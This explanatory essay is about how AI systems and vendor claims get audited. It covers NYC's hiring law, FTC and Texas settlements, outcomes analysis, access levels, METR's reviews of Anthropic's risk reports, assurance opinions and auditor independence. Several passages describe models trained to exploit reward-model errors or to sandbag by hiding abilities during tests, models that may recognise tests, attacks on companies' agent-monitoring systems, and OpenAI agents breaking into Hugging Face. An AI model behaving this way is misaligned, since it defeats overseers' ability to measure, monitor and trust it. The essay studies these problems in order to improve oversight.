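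The state auditors reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective", partly because of poor complaint handling and inaccurate compliance reviews. The department has agreed to adopt most of the 13 recommendations.

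According to the comptroller's statement, reprinted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble when employers did not disclose that they used AI or did not post an audit. If an employer has no audit on its website, that is only a potential violation, because the employer may not use a tool that the law covers. To find out, an investigator would need another record, such as the employer's software contracts or a vendor's list of customers.

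Because the comptroller audited the department, the findings do not show whether any hiring tool discriminates.

A later audit by the comptroller, published in August 2026, found a similar weakness in the city's own use of AI. The city relies on its agencies to report which tools they have, according to City & State (2026). A spokesperson for the city's technology office pointed out that its annual report in March had listed a record number of algorithmic tools. That figure is encouraging, but agencies could still have left out any number of tools.

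### Advertised error rates

When a company makes precise claims about accuracy in its advertising, a consumer protection authority may ask for the evidence. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought such a case against Workado, which sells a tool for detecting AI-written text. According to an FTC notice (2025), Workado claimed that its detector was more than 98% accurate across all types of text from programs like ChatGPT and Claude. In its complaint, the FTC cited independent testing in which the detector was right only 53% of the time on general-purpose content.

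That gap is too large to be due to chance. Even if the testers had used only 100 texts, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 43% to 62%. Workado's claim covered all types of text, so a poor result on one common type was enough to contradict it, though the detector may have done well on academic writing.

The FTC also alleged that Workado had misdescribed the detector's training data. The company advertised a wide range of sources, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but had used only academic abstracts and text from ChatGPT, according to Covington's *AI Content Detection Company Settles FTC Allegations of Misrepresentations* (2025). Any customer with a collection of texts could have measured the detector's accuracy, but an investigator needs the company's own records to establish what it was trained on, because a detector can do badly on blog posts even if its developer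 trained it on some.

The case ended in a settlement, so no court tested the allegations. The FTC approved the final order on 28 August 2025, according to Frankfurt Kurnit's *FTC’s AI Crackdown Continues*. The order prohibits Workado from making claims about accuracy unless it has "competent and reliable evidence" for them.

Texas reached a different kind of settlement in September 2024 with Pieces Technologies, whose software drafts summaries of patients' records. At least four major Texas hospitals used it, and the company had announced more than 5.4 million summaries, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*. Pieces advertised rates of "critical" and "severe" hallucinations, meaning false or misleading output, of less than 0.001% and less than 1 per 100,000, as Troutman Pepper (2024) describes.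 (The two limits are the same number.)

An auditor would first have to ask what Pieces was counting. If the advertised rate means that one summary in 100,000 contains a severe error, 5.4 million summaries would include about 54 with such errors. If it means one statement in 100,000, and each summary has 50 statements, about 2,700 summaries would have severe errors, or one in 2,000. The result also depends on who decides which errors are severe.

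Reviewers would have to read about 300,000 independent summaries and find no severe errors to conclude, with 95% confidence, that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000 summaries. At five minutes per summary, that would take about 25,000 hours. Counting complaints from doctors takes less work, but it misses every error that no doctor noticed.

The attorney general found the advertised rate "likely inaccurate", according to Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*. Under the settlement, Pieces must either disclose clearly what its metrics mean or have a third party substantiate them. The company told the HIPAA Journal that it "vigorously denies any wrongdoing" and believes it stated its rate accurately. The settlement did not resolve this disagreement, so an auditor with only the public documents could not determine whether the advertised rate was accurate.

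### Comparing predictions with later events

If a system makes predictions, an auditor can check them against what later happens. Bank supervisors call this outcomes analysis. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as comparing a model's outputs with the corresponding real-world outcomes to judge how well the model serves its purpose. The Federal Reserve and two other US agencies issued the document in April to replace guidance from 2011. Back-testing is a form of outcomes analysis in which a bank checks past predictions. If the errors persistently exceed a threshold the bank has set, the bank may need to adjust or rebuild the model.

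The inspectorate explains how this would work for OXREC. The service would take everyone it assessed at least two years ago, find out who reoffended, and calculate two statistics:

- **Area under the curve (AUC)** measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who reoffended had a higher score than a randomly chosen person who did not. A value of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.
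- **Calibration** measures whether the predicted chances are right. Of 100 people with a predicted risk of 20%, about 20 should reoffend. If only ten do, the tool overestimated their risk.

A tool can rank people correctly and still be poorly calibrated. If every score from a well-calibrated tool were halved, the ranking and the AUC would stay the same, but 40 out of 100 people with a score of 20% would reoffend. The swapped formulas raised scores for people outside prison and lowered them for prisoners, so checking calibration separately for each group would have given the service the best chance of noticing the error.

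Outcomes analysis is especially useful to organizations that buy their software. The Federal Reserve notes that a vendor may not give a bank the code, data or method behind its model, and recommends outcomes analysis and monitoring for vendor models too. The hospital could do the same with the triage assistant by tracing emergency patients back to their referral letters. Specialists would still need to read those letters, because a patient can become seriously ill even if nothing in the letter suggested urgency.

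The US guidance is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank merely for departing from it. It excludes generative AI and AI agents as too new and fast-changing. *Model Risk Management* (2026), the version issued by the OCC, which supervises national banks, announces plans to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI, including generative AI and AI agents. The method itself applies to any system whose outputs can turn out right or wrong.

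### People whose outcomes nobody sees

Outcomes analysis can miss a system's errors when the system's output determines whose outcomes become known. Suppose a bank's model assesses 1,000 loan applicants and the bank lends to the 600 it recommends. Of those, 570 repay and 30 default. The bank claims that its model is right about 95% of applicants, but that figure covers only the 600 who received loans. Nobody knows how many of the 400 rejected applicants would have repaid.

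If all 400 rejected applicants would have defaulted, the model was right about 970 of the 1,000 applicants, or 97%. If all 400 would have repaid, it was right about only 570, or 57%. The bank's loan records are the same in either case, so more years of them would not settle the claim.

The bank could lend to a random sample of the people its model rejects, though it would lose money on some of those loans. If it lent to 40 of the 400 and four defaulted, the default rate among rejected applicants would be between 4% and 23%, at 95% confidence. The model would then be right about roughly 59% to 66% of all applicants. That would contradict the claim of 95% accuracy, which the ordinary loan records could not do.

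A Dutch scheme that compensated businesses for lost revenue during the pandemic had a related gap. The agency's algorithm approved low-risk applications automatically. Officials reviewed only the rest, and only they could reject an application. The agency used earlier experience to improve the algorithm, but the Court of Audit found no analysis of how the amounts granted differed from the applications, so it remained unclear whether the agency had rightly approved or rejected them. Reviewing the high-risk applications would not reveal mistakes among the automatic approvals, so the agency would also have to review a random sample of those.

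Sometimes the prediction changes the outcome. If a judge keeps someone in prison partly because of a high OXREC score, that person has little opportunity to reoffend, so the prediction looks like an overestimate. If the triage assistant flags a patient and a specialist then prevents a stroke, the records show a healthy patient and an apparently unnecessary flag.

Random samples are not always acceptable. No court would release a random selection of high-risk prisoners to test a formula. The hospital's task is easier because it can take a random sample without withholding care from anyone. Two specialists can judge the urgency of randomly chosen unflagged letters from the text, regardless of what happened to the patients afterwards.

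### What each kind of investigator can establish

Diakopoulos (2026), in *Auditing AI Behavior*, argues that audits produce information for others to act on but do not guarantee accountability. The quality of that information depends on the auditor's independence, access and methods. The Dutch and American cases show how much the questions an investigator can answer depend on the available evidence.

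| Investigator | Evidence | What it revealed | What stayed open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator or inspectorate that can demand records | Code, version history, interviews | OXREC's software departed from the published formula from 2018 | Whether the errors changed any sentence |
| Public auditor with access to files | Documents, interviews, some access to the models | The identity-data agency could not check its photo software | Whether that software treats groups differently |
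| Tester from outside | Outputs for chosen inputs | Workado's detector was right about half the time on general text | What data the company had trained it on |

More access does not always produce a better answer. The Court of Audit could read the identity-data agency's files, but they contained little about how the photo software worked. A researcher with a few thousand test photos and permission to run them through the software could have measured whether it rejected some groups more often. However, testing OXREC in 2025 could not have shown when its errors began, which the version history did.

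Outsiders can also study a system's past behavior by collecting data donated by the people it affected. Diakopoulos considers this data more realistic than data from simulated users. A patients' association could ask its members to share their referral letters and say whether the hospital saw them quickly. Patients whom the assistant missed may be more likely to respond, however, so the association could use the letters to prove that misses occurred but would learn little about how often.

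Regulators have the strongest powers, but they often settle before either side has to prove its claims. The company typically accepts restrictions without admitting fault, and the public may never see the test data. A public auditor usually can't force a company or agency to change its system, but it publishes its method and reasoning, so readers can judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion.

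The remedy also depends on whether a claim is false or unsupported. If evidence contradicts the claim, someone has to correct the system or the documentation. The probation service, for example, began to repair OXREC's code. If evidence is missing, the organization can gather it or stop making the claim. The FTC's order gives Workado that choice and puts the burden of proof on the company, which may not advertise a figure merely because nobody has disproved it.

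An auditor can't go that far and has to call a claim undecidable when too many records are missing. The health authority that reads the hospital auditor's report can be stricter, for example by requiring the hospital to withdraw its 95% figure until it has the records to support it.

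## How access and independence limit the auditor's conclusion

Unless a law or contract gives the auditor wider rights, the hospital and its supplier decide what the auditor sees. They may also choose and pay the auditor. An auditor who saw little can't support a strong conclusion, and readers have less reason to trust one who depends on the company.

### What each kind of access lets an auditor establish

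Casper, Ezell and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that outside auditors need more than the ability to query an AI model. Black-box access lets an auditor send queries and read the answers. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the model's weights and the intermediate values it computes, and retrain a copy. "Outside-the-box" access covers material around the model, such as training data, code, internal test results and documentation. An auditor would also want to interview staff.

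| Access | What the auditor of the triage assistant could find out | What would stay open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | How often the assistant flags urgent letters today | Which version answered; what it did in August |
| Weights and internals | Whether the model has weaknesses that ordinary test letters don't reveal | Whether the hospital uses this copy; what it did in August |
| Training records, staff and internal documents | Whether the test letters were in the training data; which version ran in August; which tests failed | How the model handles a new kind of letter |

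Auditors most need access to the weights when a company claims that its model *cannot* do something. Suppose the company claims that its model can't explain how to make a certain poison. If the model refuses every request, an auditor who can only send queries doesn't know whether it lacks the knowledge or has it but refuses to share it. An auditor with the weights can retrain a copy to stop refusing and then ask again.

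Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested the value of access in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They trained a model to please the program that scored its answers during training, even by exploiting that program's errors, and asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them its aim. The three teams with the weights and the training data identified the aim. The fourth, which could only query the model, did not. Each team had both the weights and the training data or neither, so the experiment can't show which made the difference. Four teams are also a very small sample.

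More access doesn't guarantee that an auditor can reach a conclusion. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), Taylor, Black and colleagues trained some models to hide their abilities during tests and asked another team to identify those models. The team could not reliably tell them from honest ones, even by studying the models' internals. Retraining brought out the hidden abilities, but it also improved honest models, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had hidden anything.

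To check the hospital's claim about July to September, the auditor needs the operating logs and the version history. The weights would be of little use, so a supplier that offered them but withheld those records would give away its most valuable secret without making the claim any easier to check.

Limited time also restricts what an auditor can conclude. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, assessed how well the model could do AI research. METR had ten business days to query the model and read its reasoning, enough to run a small number of its own tests. It relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. METR called the assessment preliminary. Under the auditors' ranking of sources, Anthropic's scores carry less weight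 than METR's own tests, no matter how many scores there are.

### How METR's access affected its conclusions about Anthropic

Anthropic publishes Risk Reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR has reviewed several of them, with access ranging from a single report to extensive internal data.

In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's argument that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. Anthropic's evidence included a survey of how people used the model. METR criticized the survey's sample size, wording and coarse questions, and found that Anthropic had counted one missing response as a "no".

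Suppose 16 people took such a survey, 15 said no and one left the answer blank. Reporting that all 16 said no would treat a missing answer as evidence. Even if all 16 had said no, up to 17% of similar staff could still say yes, at 95% confidence.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including its own test results and the lack of public reports that the model had automated a key field. The lack of reports is weak evidence, since a company that had automated a field might not disclose it, but METR's tests are stronger evidence. Its review therefore supports Anthropic's conclusion but not the argument Anthropic had documented for it.

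On 20 October, METR published a review of another part of Anthropic's August report, on misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developers didn't intend). *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) is based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low. But they described the report as "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

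Jurkovic and colleagues agreed with Anthropic mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and gave less weight to its safeguards and alignment training. That reason weakens as models become more capable, so the October conclusion is poor evidence about the next model. The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one, and these led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

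METR had much more access for its November work on how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) used a private version of the August report and extensive other internal data. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, and thought those models had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold by then.

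*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the public and private versions of the August report, which differed on this point. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97, at which a year's progress takes about 6.1 months, compared with six months at a factor of two. The public statement was compatible with the private estimate but omitted how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was. METR could check this only because it had the private version.

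Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, so readers could not see it. Anthropic said it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers".

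The redactions matter more because much of the hidden evidence was ambiguous. METR reports that this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to combine it. Readers might weigh the evidence differently, but because they can't see it, they can only decide whether to trust METR's judgment.

METR's terms for such work, set out on 14 October, allow it to disclose whether a company has redacted anything and whether any finding depends significantly on the redacted material. The November assessment also has a table of the important evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, so readers at least know where the gaps are. The terms for the October misalignment review allowed Anthropic to veto the whole document, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

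Deep access doesn't always lead to heavy redaction. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* on the risk from AI agents that the companies use internally. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the report.

Accountants don't publish their working papers either, but they need a license, follow published standards and can be sued for careless work. In the United States, a public board also inspects audits of listed companies and can look at the files. Readers of a redacted AI assessment have fewer of these protections, so they have more need to see the evidence.

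### Which opinion the auditor can sign

When accountants finish an assurance engagement, they have to choose from a short list of conclusions, usually called opinions. Under ISAE 3000, the auditor gives an unmodified opinion if the evidence is sufficient and the claim is free of material error. An error is material if it could affect the decisions of the people who rely on the claim. If there is a problem, the opinion depends on what kind it is and how far it spreads:

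| Problem | Material but confined | Material and pervasive |
|---|---|---|
| The auditor couldn't get enough evidence | Qualified opinion | Disclaimer: the auditor gives no opinion |
| The evidence shows that the claim is wrong | Qualified opinion | Adverse opinion |

In a qualified opinion, the auditor accepts the claim "except for" a stated problem. A problem is pervasive if it affects all or a very large part of the claim.

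Suppose the hospital's auditor has the supplier's test, in which version 3.2 flagged 192 of 200 urgent letters (96%, with a 95% interval of 92.3% to 98.0%). Hashes confirm that the hospital ran the same version all quarter, but it lost the assistant's log for August. The letters still exist, and specialists have judged 400 of the quarter's referrals urgent, 267 of them in July and September and 133 in August. The assistant flagged 259 of the 267 in time, or 97.0%.

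The assistant's rate for the quarter could be anywhere from 64.8% (259 of 400), if it missed every urgent letter in August, to 98.0% (392 of 400), if it flagged them all in time. The claim of at least 95% requires 380 flags, so it is true only if the assistant flagged at least 121 of the 133 urgent August letters in time, or 91.0%.

The test makes the claim more plausible, because even the lower end of its interval is above 91.0%, but the auditor cannot use it to fill the gap and establish what happened in August. The supplier tested letters from other hospitals and did not check whether flags arrived within an hour. The fault that destroyed the log may also have stopped the assistant. Matching hashes show which software the hospital had installed, but not that it was running.

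Before giving up, the auditor should look for other records. The specialists' booking system may have stored the time at which each flag arrived. If it shows 125 timely flags in August, the rate is at least 384 out of 400, or 96.0%, even if the assistant missed the other eight letters, and the auditor can give an unmodified opinion. If it reliably shows that only 91 of the 133 August letters got a timely flag, the rate is 350 out of 400, or 87.5%, and the auditor gives an adverse opinion.

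If the auditor finds nothing, a disclaimer is the best choice. Although the gap is confined to one month, that month contains a third of the urgent letters, and the claim is a single rate for the whole quarter. Someone reading a qualified opinion with the words "except for August" might assume the 95% was otherwise reliable, when the true figure could be 65%. A qualified opinion would suit a smaller gap, such as the twelve missing referrals that left the rate between 94.2% and 97.1%.

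The hospital could instead ask for a separate opinion on July and September only. The auditor could support a claim of 95% for those months, as long as they explained in the report why August was missing.

The auditor should respond differently if the hospital has the August log but refuses to hand it over. Under ISAE 3000, if the auditor expects before accepting the engagement that a restriction will lead to a disclaimer, the auditor must decline unless the law requires the engagement. If the hospital refuses later, the auditor must also consider what it might be hiding and whether its other statements are reliable.

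METR's conclusions don't fit these categories, and in 2024 it explained that it hadn't meant to claim it had audited anything. An accountant who found the evidence as inadequate as Jurkovic and colleagues did would probably have disclaimed an opinion, and a disclaimer doesn't include a best guess. METR's format is more informative because it includes an expert's best guess. It is also easier to misuse, since a company could truthfully announce that METR agreed with it and leave out how little the evidence had established.

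### Levels of assurance and safety cases

Limited and reasonable assurance differ in how much risk of a wrong conclusion the auditor accepts. *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026), from the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), proposes a four-level scale for AI companies, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. AAL-1 consists of audits of particular systems over a limited time, while AAL-4 is continuous verification that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. AVERI recommends AAL-1 as a baseline for developers of advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones.

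The scale is useful because it shows how far the auditor had to trust the company. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its report, along with other material, so METR could compare what the public would see with what Anthropic had written. But METR acknowledged that its practices would not work against a developer that tried to game the review, because it couldn't check whether everything it received was true. METR had far more to compare in the November assessment, but a company that wanted to deceive it could still have chosen what to show.

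An auditor also needs to know how a company gets from its evidence to its claim. A safety case sets this out as a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It breaks the main claim into smaller ones and gives evidence for each, so someone who disagrees can point to the exact step that fails.

The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), the August report that METR reviewed, has eight numbered claims. Claim 1 is that the models are unlikely to be concealing strong abilities. Claim 3 is that severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed is very unlikely. Anthropic supports it with four smaller claims, including one based on experience with earlier models and one on its alignment tests. Claim 5 is that the company's safeguards would probably prevent catastrophic harm from some kinds of misalignment. Claim 7 is that Anthropic has considered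 enough of the ways things could go wrong.

An auditor can check the evidence for each claim and still reach the wrong conclusion if the claims share a weakness. The main claim in a simple safety case for the triage assistant is that almost no urgent letter goes unread for more than a day. The assistant missed 12 of the 400 urgent letters, and nurses read every letter it doesn't flag. If the nurses overlook one urgent letter in ten, they would overlook about one of the 12. But the assistant probably misses the letters that are hardest to understand, and the nurses may overlook half of those. Six patients would then go unnoticed. Separate tests of the assistant and the nurses would not reveal this shared weakness, so the auditor has to test the nurses on letters that the assistant missed.

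Anthropic lists as a limitation of its argument that its models may recognize tests more often than it believes. A model that recognized tests could look both less capable and better aligned than it was, which would weaken Claims 1 and 3 together. An auditor should therefore not treat the two claims as independent safeguards.

Safety cases also make it easier to hide a weak step among many sound ones. An auditor who checks 20 pieces of evidence and finds 19 in order may be reassured, but the argument fails if it depends on the twentieth. So it makes sense to begin with the steps the argument depends on most. For METR in October, those were the steps about limited capabilities.

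Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies' statements about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove cleanly. There are also no settled methods for measuring the risk. Cotra therefore doubts that auditors can make much use of these statements yet. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of an incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face, would rather have outside investigators produce new evidence, as scientists do, than check companies' claims.

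A claim such as "the risk is low" gives an auditor no threshold or decision rule. But companies also make narrower claims in the same safety cases, for example about which of a model's actions a monitoring system reviews. An auditor could test those claims with the methods that work for the triage assistant while researchers worked on the rest of the argument.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

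An auditor whom the company can dismiss may hesitate to report bad news. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) answers no, arguing that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR has also disclosed that some of its staff have close social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that the independence rules for accountants would probably require METR to withdraw.

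METR is funded by donations, though AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them. Its policy is to disclose any conflict of interest it can't remove. In August 2026, it announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. METR was not paid for its assessment of Mythos 5.1, but Anthropic could edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

METR's conduct since Gyges wrote in September is some evidence of independence. It publicly called Anthropic's evidence on misalignment inadequate and judged that the company had plausibly crossed a threshold earlier than Anthropic had stated. The objection about authority still holds, because Anthropic decided what METR could see and publish. A company that dislikes a review can also refuse the next one, even though METR is funded by donations.

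Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should have the expertise to assess advanced models, including an understanding of how tests can go wrong. They should not own shares in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. The announcement, published on 15 October, also says that a METR team had started to receive "employee-like access". Work on the misalignment review published five days later had begun before this, and its reviewers did not have that access.

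Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had promised such access in September. In a passage that Gyges quotes, he wrote that the evaluators would check whether the company followed its safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its finished models and how it trains them. He compared the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. The comparison fits what the evaluators can see, but bank supervisors get their powers from the law, and a bank can't remove them.

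The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is also voluntary. According to Anthropic, companies that signed it pledged to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators. A company can keep that promise and still choose an evaluator it expects to be friendly. State law has allowed this too. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers of advanced AI to publish how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but as signed it did not require an outside audit.

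Companies choose and pay their own auditors in ordinary accounting as well, but evidence from pollution audits suggests that changing this can make audits more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. Factories there normally hired their own auditors, who systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was usually higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories reduced their pollution.

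The researchers made several changes at once, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from payment alone. Smoke measurements are also much easier to repeat than measurements of catastrophic risk. The closest equivalent for AI would be to assign evaluators to companies from a pool, pay them from a fund to which every company contributes, and have a second team repeat part of each assessment. The pool would be small at first because so few evaluators can test the most advanced models.

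Someone also has to judge the evaluators. Accreditation bodies check the firms that issue ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and EU member states designate notified bodies. For investigations of advanced AI, Cotra relies instead on evaluators publishing their evidence and methods, so that other scientists can see which evaluators are competent and which are too friendly. The November redactions protected Anthropic's secrets, but they are worrying because they also made METR's work harder to judge.

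Accreditation and publication make up for each other's weaknesses. An accreditor with access to the files could check redacted work, but might set a low standard or look only at paperwork. Outside scientists may be better at noticing a poor argument, but they can only assess what they can read. Cotra acknowledges that even the Hugging Face report, which aimed to be open, did not include the investigators' prompts or code.

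### Why companies limit access, and how to reduce the risk

Companies have serious reasons to restrict what auditors see and publish. Anthropic points out that some safety information could help people misuse its models, and that other information, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anyone who obtained a copy of the weights could run the model without the company's safeguards. Each auditor also takes up employees' time.

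Evaluators can also be targets. In 2026, attackers stole a key from METR that gave access to public models, and later probed its public systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information, but the incidents show that every organization with access to a company's secrets is another place someone could steal them from.

METR (2026) describes some simple precautions it takes when a company gives it access to an unreleased model. Only the researchers on that project can see the model's answers, everyone refers to the model by an invented animal name, and METR keeps a separate, secret copy of the software for each evaluation. Companies can further reduce the risk of leaks by having auditors work on the company's premises, on computers that nobody can copy files from. For a narrow question, such as a model's score on a secret test, a secure enclave can produce a signed result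 without showing the auditor the weights.

These methods protect information the auditor uses, but they don't help if the auditor needs to publish it. A company has a weaker case for redacting the failures of a monitoring system than the details of a training method, since a competitor gains little from failures the company has already fixed. According to METR, outsiders given access found new vulnerabilities in the systems Anthropic and OpenAI use to monitor their own agents. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system, and a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, did the same at OpenAI.

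If evidence has to stay secret, a company could let a second evaluator, chosen by someone else, examine the same material and publish whether it agrees with the first. The company could also promise to release the material after a fixed delay. Details of the pace of Anthropic's research in October 2026 may be valuable to competitors now, but will probably be much less valuable in two years. A release then would come too late to help anyone decide whether the company should slow down today, but it would let others find out how good METR's judgment had been.

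The triage supplier has an easier task because the auditor can check the hospital's claim without seeing the supplier's weights or training methods. But if the supplier withholds the August log as a trade secret, the auditor will lack that evidence just as if the hospital had lost it.
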